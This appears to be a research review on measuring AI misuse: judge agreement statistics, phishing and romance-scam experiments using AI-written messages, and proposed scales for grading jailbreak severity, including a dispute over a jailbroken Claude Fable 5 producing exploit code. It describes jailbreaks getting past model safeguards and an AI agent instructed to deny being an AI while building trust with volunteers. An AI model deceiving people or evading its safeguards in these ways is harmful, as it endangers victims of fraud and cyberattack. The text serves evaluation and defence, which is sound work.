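Judges tend to make the same mistakes. In the weapons part of FORTRESS, the three judges agreed with human labels between 85.5% and 87.6% of the time. If their errors had been independent, their majority vote would have matched the human labels about 95% of the time, but it matched only 88.4% of the time. Over the whole set, the panel's F1 score was 92.98%, barely above the 92.90% of o3 alone. All three judges were also among the models under test, which could affect their scores if models favour their own responses. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found requests on which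 its judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong. A panel is still a reasonable precaution when testers don't know which judge is best, but it doesn't replace human labels.

#### Fleiss' kappa

Simple agreement can be misleading when one verdict is much more common than the other. Two judges who each call 90% of responses refusals, without looking at them, would agree on about 82%. Fleiss' kappa corrects for this kind of chance agreement:

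κ = (*P* − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

*P* is the observed agreement, the share of pairs of judges who give a response the same label, averaged over all responses. *P*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, calculated by squaring each label's share of all votes and adding the results. Kappa is 1 when judges agree perfectly and 0 when they agree as often as chance would predict.

Five judges form ten pairs. All ten pairs agree if the vote is unanimous, six agree if it is four to one, and four agree if it is three to two. Suppose a panel judges 100 responses and is unanimous on 70, splits four to one on 20 and splits three to two on 10. Then *P*, the average share of pairs that agree, is 0.70 × 1 + 0.20 × 0.6 + 0.10 × 0.4, or 0.86. If half of all votes are for "success", *P*ₑ, the agreement expected by chance, is 0.5 and kappa is 0.72. If only a tenth are, *P*ₑ is 0.82 and kappa falls to 0.22, even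 though the judges disagree just as often. A low kappa is therefore quite likely for a well-defended model that rarely gives harmful answers, so testers should report the raw agreement as well.

Young and Moody used a majority vote of five models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Zhipu AI and Alibaba to sort requests for code from requests for knowledge. They report a kappa of 0.876 and unanimous votes on 69.3% of the 3,133 prompts. These two figures are hard to reconcile. Even if all the remaining votes had been four to one, the average agreement between pairs of judges (*P*) would be only 0.877. The agreement expected by chance (*P*ₑ) can't be below 0.5 with two labels, so kappa could be at most about 0.75. The reported value may be the raw agreement, or some judges may have failed to label some prompts.

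Young and Moody also report that every prompt reached the three-vote threshold. This doesn't show how clear the cases were, because with five votes and two labels, one label always gets at least three. To find doubtful cases, testers could have a person review every three-to-two split. Anyone who uses such a panel to judge responses would need to test it again on responses, since Young and Moody's panel labelled only requests.

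### Correcting for the judge's errors

Testers who know how often a judge is wrong can correct the success rate it reports. Suppose a judge correctly labels 90% of harmful responses and 90% of harmless ones, and reports a 30% success rate on 1,000 responses. The true rate is 25%, because the judge would flag 225 of the 250 harmful responses and 75 of the 750 harmless ones, for a total of 300.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

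true rate = (*p* + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)

Here *p* is the reported success rate, and *q*₁ and *q*₀ are the shares of harmful and harmless responses, respectively, that the judge labels correctly. In the example, this gives (0.30 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.20 / 0.80, or 25%. The correction can also raise a rate. If 80% of responses were harmful, the reported rate with the same judge would be only 74%.

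*A Coin Flip for Safety* uses a simpler correction, multiplying the reported rate by the judge's precision. In the example, precision is 225 out of 300, or 75%, so the corrected rate is 22.5%. This is too low because the correction removes the 75 false alarms but doesn't add the 25 harmful responses the judge missed.

The two accuracy figures must be estimated from responses that people have labelled, so they are uncertain too. If the testers used 100 harmful and 100 harmless responses for this, and the main test had 1,000 responses, Lee and colleagues' method would give a 95% confidence interval of about 17% to 31%. An interval that ignored the judge's errors would run from about 27% to 33% and miss the true rate. Most of the uncertainty comes from the 100 harmless responses, because harmless responses are three times as common in the main test. Lee and colleagues therefore suggest labelling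 a small pilot sample first to decide which kind to label more of.

The correction works badly with a weak judge. If the judge is right only 55% of the time on both kinds of response, the denominator is 0.10, so a one-point error in the reported percentage becomes a ten-point error in the estimate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the corrected rate can then be less accurate than the uncorrected one, and that comparisons can put models in the wrong order. The judge's accuracy should also be measured on the system and attacks under test, because a judge may make different errors on different systems.

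Very low success rates are hard to measure even with a good judge. A judge that wrongly flags 10% of harmless responses would flag about 10% of the responses from a model that never gave harmful help. If it flagged only 8%, the formula would give a success rate of −2.5%, which testers would have to treat as zero. In a test with 1,000 responses, it makes more sense for people to read all 80 flagged responses, plus a random sample of the others to estimate how many successes the judge missed.

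## Experiments on whether AI-written fraud works on people

A judge's high rating of a scam message is weak evidence that the message would cause harm, because it must still get past spam filters, and the recipient must read it, believe it and act on it. Suppose a criminal sends 1,000 emails, filters let 500 through, 10% of those recipients click the link, and a fifth of those who click type in a password, so the criminal gets ten passwords. A better-written email that doubled the click rate would still get only ten if filters let only 250 emails through.

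The harm that AI adds also depends on what the criminal would have sent without it. Researchers therefore compare AI-written messages with other messages, ideally choosing at random which one each person gets. They can't let volunteers lose their savings, so they measure something safer, such as clicks on a harmless link.

### Emails sent to real inboxes

In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) randomly divided 101 people into four groups to test spear phishing, which is phishing tailored to its recipient. In the control group, which received an ordinary phishing email, 12% clicked. The click rate was 54% for an email written by human experts, 54% for emails that AI researched and wrote by itself, and 56% for emails that AI wrote with some human help.

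The two rates of 54% don't show that AI matched experts at the same task. The AI tool searched the web for each person and wrote about that person's projects and interests, while the experts wrote a single email for everyone in their group. The groups were also small, with about 25 people in each, so the true difference between the AI and the experts could be as large as 28 percentage points in either direction.

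*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment, which gave the human writer the same task as the AI. The researchers sent one email to each of 7,741 employees of TU Braunschweig, a German university, as part of its regular phishing training. Web searches on the employees' email addresses had found public information about 4,010 of them. For 3,310 of these, open models running on local machines summarised the search results and wrote a personal email. A senior researcher wrote to another 100, spending five minutes on research and two on writing for each.

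The other 600 people with public information served as controls. Half received a fake password reset adapted from the university's earlier training, and half received a survey invitation written by GPT-4o. The 3,731 employees without public information each received one of these two generic emails as well. The table shows how many people clicked, as a share of emails delivered.

| Email | People with public information | People without |
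|---|---|---|
| Personal, written by AI | 330 of 3,177 (10.4%) | not sent |
| Personal, written by a researcher | 24 of 99 (24.2%) | not sent |
| Generic, written by AI | 18 of 264 (6.8%) | 47 of 1,471 (3.2%) |
| Generic, written by people | 14 of 283 (4.9%) | 65 of 1,635 (4.0%) |

Czybik and colleagues report that AI personalisation almost tripled the click rate, from 3.9% of all generic emails to 10.0% of AI-personalised emails sent. Their more exact ratio of 2.74 appears to include the researcher's emails as well as the AI's. A larger problem is that most recipients of generic emails had no public information available about them, and these people clicked on generic emails less often than other recipients.

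A fairer comparison uses only people with public information, whom the researchers assigned at random. Their click rate was 5.9% for generic emails and 10.4% for personal ones written by AI, about 1.8 times as high (95% confidence interval roughly 1.25 to 2.5). Personal emails clearly did better, but probably by less than the headline figure.

Part of the remaining difference may come from the emails' topics and senders rather than from personal details. The personal emails were mostly about conferences, collaborations and the like, and a model chose a sender to suit each recipient. The generic emails were about passwords and a survey, and staff had seen similar password emails in training. Another control group that received a conference invitation without personal details would help separate these effects.

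More information about a person did not make the AI's emails more effective. Czybik and colleagues split recipients into three groups by the length of the profile the AI had compiled. The click rate was 12.7% for the shortest profiles, 12.1% for the middle group and 6.3% for the longest. Among people with the longest profiles, generic emails did almost as well, at 5.5%. The researchers found that emails based on long profiles were vaguer because they reused fewer concrete details. People with a large public presence may also be more wary of unexpected invitations.

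The researcher's emails drew clicks more than twice as often as the AI's, but took far more work. Czybik and colleagues estimate that their system produced 4,010 emails for about $120, or $0.03 each, most of it for renting a processor. On these figures, each click cost about 30 cents with AI and took about half an hour of an expert's time without it. The estimate leaves out the cost of building the system.

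The click rates for AI-written emails were 54% in one experiment and about 10% in the other, but the difference doesn't mean that AI has become worse at phishing, because the experiments used different models and populations. Heiding and colleagues' volunteers had signed up to receive targeted emails in return for a $5 gift card or donation. The Braunschweig staff had been warned about phishing a week before the first emails and told to delete anything suspicious. Comparisons within each experiment are therefore much more informative than the rates themselves.

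### What people say they would click

In September 2026, news outlets reported that AI had done better than people at phishing in research at Brigham Young University (BYU). KSL's *AI is making spear phishing scams more successful, BYU research finds* reported that AI-written messages fooled people about 28% of the time, compared with 21% for human-written ones, and that AI matched or outperformed humans "in 80% of cases".

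In a pilot study, 25 participants each ranked 12 printed text messages and marked the point in the ranking at which they would start to click. None of them received a scam message on their phone. GPT-4 wrote half of the messages, and students with little experience of phishing wrote the other half. The odds that a participant would click (the chance of clicking divided by the chance of not clicking) were 1.43 times as high for GPT-4's messages, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.85 to 2.45, so the students' messages may have been just as effective or more so.

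The 80% is the estimated probability that the AI's messages were more effective on average, not the share of comparisons in which AI did at least as well. The result is also older than it appears from the headlines, since the study began around three years earlier, according to Daily Herald's *Raising the alarm* (2026).

KSL also reported that people were 2.3 times as likely to click on a message that mentioned a coworker as on one from a generic organisation. That figure probably comes from a second BYU study, *Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026), in which 180 working adults in the United States each judged up to eight simulated emails. GPT-4o wrote the emails using increasing amounts of information about the recipient. The lowest level included only the person's workplace. The next levels added their name and job title, then their responsibilities, and finally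 a coworker and a shared project.

Each added level raised the average rating for convincingness by 2.4 points out of 100 and the odds that people said they would click by 28%. From the lowest level to the highest, that is about 7 points and roughly double the odds. The evidence about coworkers is weaker because GPT-4o chose the apparent sender of each message and the researchers added this comparison after collecting the data. GPT-4o had a coworker's name only at the highest level, so messages that used one could also draw on more of the other details.

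Participants said that details matching their work made a message more believable, but wrong or vague ones made them suspicious. This may explain why extra detail has a limited effect, and it fits the Braunschweig result, in which longer profiles did not lead to more clicks. Francia and colleagues included no human-written messages, so their study can't show whether AI is better than people at phishing.

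### A week of conversation

In a romance-baiting scam, a criminal befriends or courts someone by text message over weeks, then steers them towards a fake investment. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, simulated the trust-building stage with 22 volunteers, who each texted two partners on WhatsApp for seven days. The volunteers believed both partners were human, but one was an AI agent running mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and instructed to deny being an AI. The other was a person recruited from the lead researcher's university.

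On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. 46% of the volunteers complied with the AI's request, compared with 18% for the human's. Volunteers also gave the AI a higher trust score, which averaged several standard questionnaires. If there were no difference in trust, a gap this large would appear by chance less than 1% of the time (p = 0.007).

News coverage made the comparison sound closer to real crime than it was. WIRED's *AI Scammers Are Better at Building Trust Than Humans* (2026) reported that AI may be able to carry out most of such a scam more effectively than people. The human partners had six hours of training and took part as one of their regular work duties, but Prada (2026) called them scammers in *AI Chatbots Are Better at Scamming People Than Human Scammers, Study Finds*. Gressel and colleagues acknowledge that these partners lacked the months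 of practice, and the desperation, of people forced to work in scam compounds.

The evidence on app installs is weaker than the evidence on trust. The percentages correspond to about ten volunteers who installed the AI's app and four who installed the human's. Gressel and colleagues call the difference significant, but an exact test for paired results would support that only if all four who installed the human's app also installed the AI's. The two partners also recommended different apps, the human a puzzle game and the AI a productivity tool, so some volunteers may have preferred the tool itself.

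It is also unclear how fully the volunteers were deceived. Some had doubts during the week, and 20 of the 22 picked out the AI once they learned that one partner was artificial. Gressel and colleagues attribute this mainly to hindsight, because most of the doubters had concluded at the time that their partner was human. That seems plausible, but asking the volunteers about each partner's identity before the reveal would have given better evidence.

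### What the outcomes leave out

Each of these experiments measured a step in a fraud that comes before the victim loses money, and a person may stop before the next step.

| Outcome | Where researchers used it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Clicking a link | Heiding and colleagues; Czybik and colleagues | Whether the person would then enter a password or make a payment |
| Saying they would click | Francia and colleagues | What people do in a busy inbox when they don't know that a message is fake |
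| Trust in a partner | Gressel and colleagues | Whether the trust would survive a request for money |
| Installing an app | Gressel and colleagues | Any real cost or risk to the person who complies |

Clicks are the measure closest to a real attack, but the researchers had to make sure their emails arrived. Heiding and colleagues based their control email on real spam. Many email programs blocked it, so they made it less suspicious until every program they tested accepted it. Czybik and colleagues had the university exempt their server from its spam filter. When they checked the filter separately, it flagged only 1 of 3,949 emails, which suggests that this filter would rarely have flagged the emails for their wording alone. Czybik and colleagues note that once someone had noticed the reused sender names, a filter could have used them to catch the campaign.

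Filters that read conversations may do no better against romance scams. Gressel and colleagues ran three moderation tools on 250 artificial dialogues from the friendly early stages of these scams, and none of the tools flagged a dialogue for a valid reason. Llama Guard 3, one of the three, flagged 97.6% of tax-scam dialogues, which contain open threats. However, the romance dialogues stopped before any request for money, so the test doesn't show whether the tools would flag one.

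The experiments also simplify the criminal's choices. A criminal with a long list of addresses could get as many clicks as personalised emails would by sending about twice as many generic ones, which cost almost nothing. AI personalisation is more useful when the number of targets is limited, as with the staff of one organisation. For a few valuable targets, the Braunschweig results suggest that a skilled person is worth the time.

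Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 romance scam insiders. Insiders said that trafficked workers were still cheaper than paying for AI models. All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards reported using ChatGPT in their daily work, mostly to translate, polish or draft messages that workers then sent. Senior staff still handled the last stage, when the victim hands over money. The usual practice was therefore a person helped by AI, which the week-long experiment did not test. Comparing such a person with one working alone would better show what AI adds to these scams today.

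### Consent, deception and debriefing

Researchers normally tell participants what will happen and let them decide whether to take part. A full explanation would spoil many phishing experiments, because people who expect a fake email read their mail more carefully. Ethics boards sometimes permit deception if the risk is low and the researchers tell participants the truth afterwards, which is called debriefing.

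Heiding and colleagues' volunteers agreed to receive targeted marketing emails. The researchers did not mention phishing or click tracking, but debriefed everyone at the end. A university ethics board had reviewed the plan, and the team later published the study in a journal as *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (2026).

The ethics board for Gressel and colleagues' study let the researchers hide that a chat partner was an AI because the risks resembled those of ordinary online messaging and the researchers could not have answered their question without deception. They screened volunteers for distress, monitored the chats, kept them platonic and limited them to a week. Volunteers could delete their data after the debriefing. The researchers recorded no adverse events, but one volunteer wrote afterwards, "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real". A debriefing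 corrects a false belief but may not remove the disappointment, which is a good reason not to run such a study for the months that a real scam can take.

The Braunschweig staff did not give individual consent and could not withdraw. Neither the university nor the researchers' institute has an ethics board, and Czybik and colleagues describe the lack of one as common in Europe. The data protection officers of both institutions approved the study, as did the university's administration and its staff council, an elected body that protects employees. The researchers read every email before sending it and removed four. Anyone who clicked saw a page that explained the exercise, and all staff received a debriefing a week after the last email.

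The staff council required anonymous results so that nobody could be punished for clicking, which meant Czybik and colleagues could not remove one person's data on request. They defend the lack of consent partly by arguing that staff would have received phishing emails in training anyway. That is a good argument for the generic emails but a weaker one for the personalized emails, since ordinary training would hardly have required profiles of thousands of employees. The researchers advise against using their design as a general template.

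Other researchers avoid deception by showing people messages that can't do anything. Francia and colleagues chose not to send real emails because they would have named coworkers and shared projects, which could have put participants, their colleagues and their employers at risk. Their participants knew that every message was simulated phishing, and none of the links worked. In the BYU pilot, participants saw the messages on paper, inside a picture of a phone.

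This approach lets one person compare many messages and explain each choice, which is hard to arrange in a real inbox. But people who know a message is fake may look harder for flaws, and some may not want to admit they would fall for it. A printed message also leaves out clues such as the sender's number. Static messages are therefore better for showing which of two messages is more convincing than for predicting how many people would click on either.

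## Grading the severity of a jailbreak

When a developer learns of a jailbreak, it has to judge how serious it is before deciding how fast to act. In June 2026, Anthropic and the US government reached opposite judgments about the same jailbreak, and customers lost access to Claude Fable 5 for more than two weeks.

### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Both run on the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon soon found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

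On June 12 the Commerce Department issued an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using the two models. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone. According to CNAS, the government had never before used these powers to restrict an AI model.

The administration described the problem as a jailbreak reported by a "highly credible trusted partner". According to CNAS, officials had heard that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken Fable 5 and apparently extracted information useful for cyberattacks. Commerce acted when Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access to the model.

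Anthropic disputed the severity the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. It complained that the government's letter gave no specifics and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. According to the company, the demonstration it had reviewed revealed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent legal process, but argued that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a product, no leading developer could release a new model.

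Over the next two weeks, Anthropic tested older and weaker models on the same material. It reports that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could all identify the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, and that every model it tried, including Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit.

This is good evidence that the results in the report gave attackers little they didn't already have. It is weaker evidence about the technique, which might also have worked on harder targets. Anthropic says the technique exposed no capability unique to Mythos, but it did not say how it checked or how many attempts the weaker models needed. It also called the behaviour routine defensive work, although its policy for Fable 5 is to block the writing of exploits. The two positions are compatible, since a safeguard can fail without much harm resulting, but they show why whether a jailbreak occurred should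 be judged separately from how severe it was.

The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on both models on June 30. By then Anthropic had trained a classifier to block the reported technique. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, reviewed the safeguards first, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result "a fragile truce". Lifting the controls did not settle who had been right, because the government would probably have lifted them after a fix whether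 the original finding was serious or trivial.

Similar disputes are likely, because developers don't expect to eliminate jailbreaks. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, an article in the security practitioner's newsletter Resilient Cyber, cites a June 2026 proof by Apostol Vassilev of the US standards agency NIST that no finite set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt. The proof doesn't measure how hard the remaining jailbreaks are to find or how much damage they would do. But if every model has some jailbreak, finding one is a poor reason by itself to take a product off the market.

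### Anthropic's draft scale

After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale that it developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The five levels are CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. Scorers rate each jailbreak on four axes.

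| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools already do as much | Output at the level of a security expert, or a large saving of experts' time, with severe consequences if misused |
| Breadth of capability gain | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | An attacker needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
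| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public, or almost as easy to find as if it were |

Capability gain measures how much a jailbreak's output helps someone with a cyberattack, while ease of weaponization measures how good that person must be at prompting language models. A jailbreak could produce excellent exploits and still require an experienced prompter to get each one. Capability gain also falls if only a few of the model's many outputs work, because the attacker then needs the expertise to identify them.

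The scorers add up the four scores to get a provisional level. Risk seems to depend on the factors multiplied together, since a dangerous capability that nobody can obtain does no harm. If each extra point stands for a several-fold increase in a factor, adding the scores amounts to multiplying the factors. Anthropic calls its levels "logarithmic in spirit", which fits this reading.

Adding scores together can't let a single factor cancel all the others, so Anthropic has a separate rule for capability gain. If a jailbreak scores zero on that axis, scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known the technique is. No other axis has this effect. For example, a technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero for breadth but can still reach a higher level through its other scores.

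The provisional level is also a floor. Anthropic may raise it if the calculation seems to understate the risk, but may not lower it. It gives three examples of reasons for raising a level:

- The model has produced something dangerous enough to need a response by itself, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software.
- The developer has no quick way to block the jailbreak.
- The jailbreak becomes materially worse in combination with other unfixed findings.

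The floor prevents a developer from calculating a high level and then explaining it away. But it protects less than it seems to, because anyone who wants a lower level can still argue for lower scores on the four axes before adding them up.

Discoverability scores are particularly easy to dispute. The UK's AI Security Institute needed only a few hours to build its first jailbreak of Fable 5, but the score can drop to zero if a trusted reporter keeps the technique confidential. Secrecy reduces the immediate risk, but it doesn't stop another skilled team from finding the same technique in an afternoon. It would be wiser to score how long the search took separately from who currently knows the technique.

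Anthropic plans to use the severity levels to decide how quickly to respond. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks, it promises to start deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirms the severity. It is also setting up a team to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock.

#### The Log4Shell example

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a critical flaw in Log4j, free software that many Java programs use to keep logs. The flaw became public in December 2021. Anthropic imagines someone jailbreaking a model to make it find Log4Shell, and scores the result at two dates.

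In the example, no other tool or model could find the flaw in December 2021. The jailbreak would have given an attacker a way into a huge number of systems that nobody knew to protect, so it scores high for capability gain. Even if the technique worked on nothing else and scored zero for breadth, Anthropic could raise the severity level because the output was a new critical flaw in widely used software.

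Every vulnerability scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak with the same output gives an attacker nothing new. Capability gain is zero, so scoring stops and the finding is rated CJS-0. This doesn't break the rule against lowering a level, because the scorers are making a new calculation against a new baseline.

The example is a convincing reason to measure severity against the tools available at the time. But a CJS level measured this way is close to useless without a date. A jailbreak reported in May could drop several levels by July if a rival company released a better model in June, so scorers should record which tools they compared it with and when.

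A more awkward problem is that a jailbreak's score depends on the target used to demonstrate it. Researchers who want to avoid creating anything dangerous will often choose an old, well-known flaw like Log4Shell. On the draft scale that demonstration scores zero, even if the same technique would also have let the model find flaws that no other model can. The scorer would have to repeat the test on harder targets before concluding that the technique gives attackers nothing. One safe way to do this would be to keep a private set of difficult vulnerabilities that software makers have already fixed.

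### What counts as already available

Anthropic uses "capability gain" to mean uplift, or how much a response adds to what an attacker could already do with other tools. The result depends on which tools the baseline includes. Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) called the choice of baseline an open question that might benefit from common industry practice. A year later, Anthropic and the government were still arguing about a baseline.

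Anthropic's baseline includes vulnerability scanners, public exploit frameworks and other AI models. It is less clear how scorers should treat a rival model that provides the same help only after a jailbreak. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* put the cost of jailbreaking Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro at under $300. If a $300 jailbreak of Grok counts as an existing tool, the models with the weakest safeguards lower the severity scores of jailbreaks on all other models. In the extreme case, two developers with equally dangerous jailbreaks could each score their own at zero by citing the other's.

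In June Anthropic stressed that other models could find the reported vulnerabilities "without requiring a bypass", and this seems the right test because it keeps jailbroken competitors out of the baseline and avoids the circular result. But a criminal who can easily jailbreak Grok gains little from a second jailbreak that produces the same material, and the test ignores this. Scorers could report the severity level both with and without jailbroken models in the baseline, which would show how much a low score depends on other companies' weak safeguards.

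Uplift also varies with the attacker. Anthropic gives its highest score for capability gain to jailbreaks that help experts, which makes sense for a model that can find flaws most specialists would miss. Most requests for malicious code are more ordinary. Suppose a jailbreak lets a teenager with no programming experience produce a familiar kind of working ransomware. An expert would gain almost nothing from it, but the teenager would gain a great deal, and there are far more people like the teenager. SecurityBrief UK reports that a technique can also count as severe if it materially reduces the expertise, time or resources needed for a harmful task. By that standard, the ransomware jailbreak should score above zero, but its exact score would depend heavily on which attacker the scorer had in mind.

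The severity level therefore corresponds only loosely to the categories Anthropic uses to decide which cyber requests to block. Anthropic prohibits ransomware outright, yet a jailbreak that produces a poor copy of existing ransomware might be rated CJS-0. Reporting only the category would overstate that finding, while reporting only the level would hide that a safeguard failed on a request it should always block.

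### Other scales

While Fable 5 was still offline, CNAS proposed four axes of its own. Universality measures whether a jailbreak works for one prompt, many prompts in one domain, or many domains. Depth measures whether it works for a single exchange, a longer conversation, or a long task the model carries out as an agent. Unlocks covers how dangerous the resulting material is and whether people could get it elsewhere. Diffusion measures how many people can obtain or reproduce the technique.

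0DIN, which rewards researchers for finding jailbreaks, calculates a score from 0 to 10. Its *Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF)* combines four numbers between 0 and 1:

JEF score = 2.5 *BV* + 1.5 *BM* + 3 *RT* + 3 *FD*

*BV* is the share of tested companies whose models the technique breaks, and *BM* is the share of tested models it breaks. *RT* (retargetability) is the share of forbidden subjects on which it works. *FD* (fidelity) is the average quality of the answers. In 0DIN's example, a technique breaks models from three of five companies and seven of ten models overall, works on two of three subjects, and produces answers with an average quality of 80%. The score is 1.5 + 1.05 + 2 + 2.4 = 6.95.

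| What the scale measures | Anthropic's CJS | CNAS | 0DIN's JEF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain over existing tools | Capability gain | Part of unlocks | Not scored |
| Range of forbidden requests | Breadth, within cyber | Universality, across domains | Retargetability, 30% of the score |
| Quality of the output | Part of capability gain | No separate axis | Fidelity, 30% |
| Number of companies and models affected | Not scored | No separate axis | 40% |
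| Long conversations and agent tasks | No separate axis | Depth | Not scored |
| How easily others can get or use it | Ease of weaponization; discoverability | Diffusion | Not scored |
| Result | Level from 0 to 4 | No number | Score from 0 to 10 |

CNAS's depth axis would be a useful addition to Anthropic's scale. A jailbreak that gets one answer about a software flaw is a smaller problem than one that still works while the model spends hours carrying out an attack. Anthropic's scorers could account for this difference under either capability gain or breadth, but two scorers might do so differently. However, CNAS gives no rule for combining its axes, so a jailbreak with great depth and little diffusion has no overall grade.

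JEF can give very different results from CJS because 0DIN ranks techniques across the whole market. If 0DIN tested 31 models from five companies, the limits it uses, a jailbreak that worked perfectly on every subject but only on the world's most capable model would score about 6.5. A technique that broke all 31 models and produced answers of 70% quality would score 9.1. That ranking suits a company that wants to know which techniques threaten the most products, but it could badly mislead a government worried about one unusually capable model.

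The two scales can move in opposite directions. If the same technique gets the same harmful answer from more rival models, JEF rises, but CJS may fall because the answer is easier to get elsewhere. 0DIN does not measure uplift directly, but as a rough baseline it rejects techniques that work only on models from xAI, Mistral and Cohere, because it has found those models too willing to break their own rules.

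JEF's standard tests also have little to do with malicious code. They cover two illegal drugs, a nerve agent, anthrax, and the opening chapter of a Harry Potter novel. Fidelity in these tests means that the answer contains the expected ingredients and conditions, or the right text. A program can't be graded the same way, because code can contain all the expected parts and still not run.

*New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, November 10, 2026) reports another scale, proposed by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. It is modelled on the scores used for software flaws and covers capability gains, scope and how easy a jailbreak is to deploy. These are close to three of Anthropic's four axes, which suggests that the leading companies are converging on a similar idea of severity. The Forum's *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025) lists board members from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind,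 Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, but none from the maker of Grok, the cheapest model to jailbreak on FAR.AI's leaderboard.

### How far software scores are a fair model

Most of these proposals borrow from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which gives each software flaw a number from 0 to 10. The base score reflects how an attacker reaches the flaw, how difficult the attack is, and how much damage it does to the affected system. Software companies, their customers and regulators have used CVSS as a common way to describe severity for nearly two decades.

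CVSS has a much worse record as a guide to which flaws to fix. Resilient Cyber cites research in which choosing flaws by CVSS score alone did no better than choosing at random. Criminals can ignore a flaw with a high score and widely exploit one with a modest score. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, has stopped basing federal repair deadlines on CVSS and uses a decision framework called SSVC instead.

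Security teams have filled part of the gap with the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates the probability that someone will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. It uses more than 1,400 features of each flaw and records of real attacks. According to Resilient Cyber, EPSS lets organisations cover the same risk with about an eighth of the repair work of a CVSS-based strategy.

Nobody has a comparable public record for jailbreaks. Anthropic's axes for ease of weaponization and discoverability are meant to predict real use, but they depend on the scorers' judgment. Developers could improve on this by measuring use directly. Anthropic, for example, keeps customer data from Fable 5 for 30 days, partly to study jailbreaks, so it could search that data for a reported technique and publish how often it appears. If dozens of unrelated accounts are already trying a technique, it is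 clearly discoverable, even if the scorers first judged otherwise.

Resilient Cyber also objects that Anthropic leaves out the setting a model is used in. The same jailbreak is far more dangerous against an agent with access to a company's live systems than against a customer service chatbot. The objection is strong when an attacker jailbreaks somebody else's product, but weaker for requests for malicious code, where the attacker is usually the customer and can run the output on any computer.

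CVSS measures damage to the system that contains a software flaw, but a jailbroken model normally suffers no damage. The victims are the people whom the attacker goes on to target. A software flaw also stays in particular versions of a program until someone repairs it, whereas a jailbreak may work on one attempt in ten, stop working after a classifier update, and return in a slightly different form.

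CVSS scores and jailbreak scores also have different users. Thousands of organisations may run the same flawed program, and each can use the CVSS score to decide whether to repair it this week or next month. When a model runs on the developer's own computers, only the developer can repair the safeguards. Customers therefore have little use for a jailbreak score, and its main users will be the developer's staff and governments deciding whether to intervene. An inflated jailbreak score could do more harm than an inflated CVSS score, because it could lead to a widely used product being taken offline rather than just wasting some engineers' time.

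### Who scores and who settles disputes

In Anthropic's draft, the company that built the model also assigns the severity level. The developer has the logs, the unprotected model and the staff to repeat a test quickly, but it also has an obvious reason to prefer a low level. Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that developers already dispute the severity of reports and decide alone when to fix the problems, and a formal scale could leave that arrangement in place.

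In the June dispute, Anthropic's main defence was that other models could do the same thing. The most powerful rule in its scale sets severity to zero when other tools can do the same thing. The rule is sensible, but if the scale had existed in June, Anthropic would presumably have scored Amazon's finding at or near CJS-0, and officials who distrusted the company's comparison with other models would have had no reason to accept the score.

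CNAS wants the government to score jailbreaks. Under its proposal, CAISI and the National Security Agency would receive reports, reproduce each jailbreak and its variants, try them on models from different companies, and assess the severity. The severity would determine the response, which could be a repair, identity checks for users or, in the most serious cases, a shutdown. The agencies would also meet developers every month to review whether attackers or defenders had the advantage. Testing the same technique across companies would answer the question that Anthropic had to answer for itself in June.

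CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which issued the June directive, so a developer could fairly doubt that CAISI would contradict the department once an order was in force. The NSA has its own interest in software vulnerabilities because it gathers foreign intelligence as well as protecting American systems. Government scoring would correct for the developer's bias, but someone independent of both the government and the developer would still need to hear appeals.

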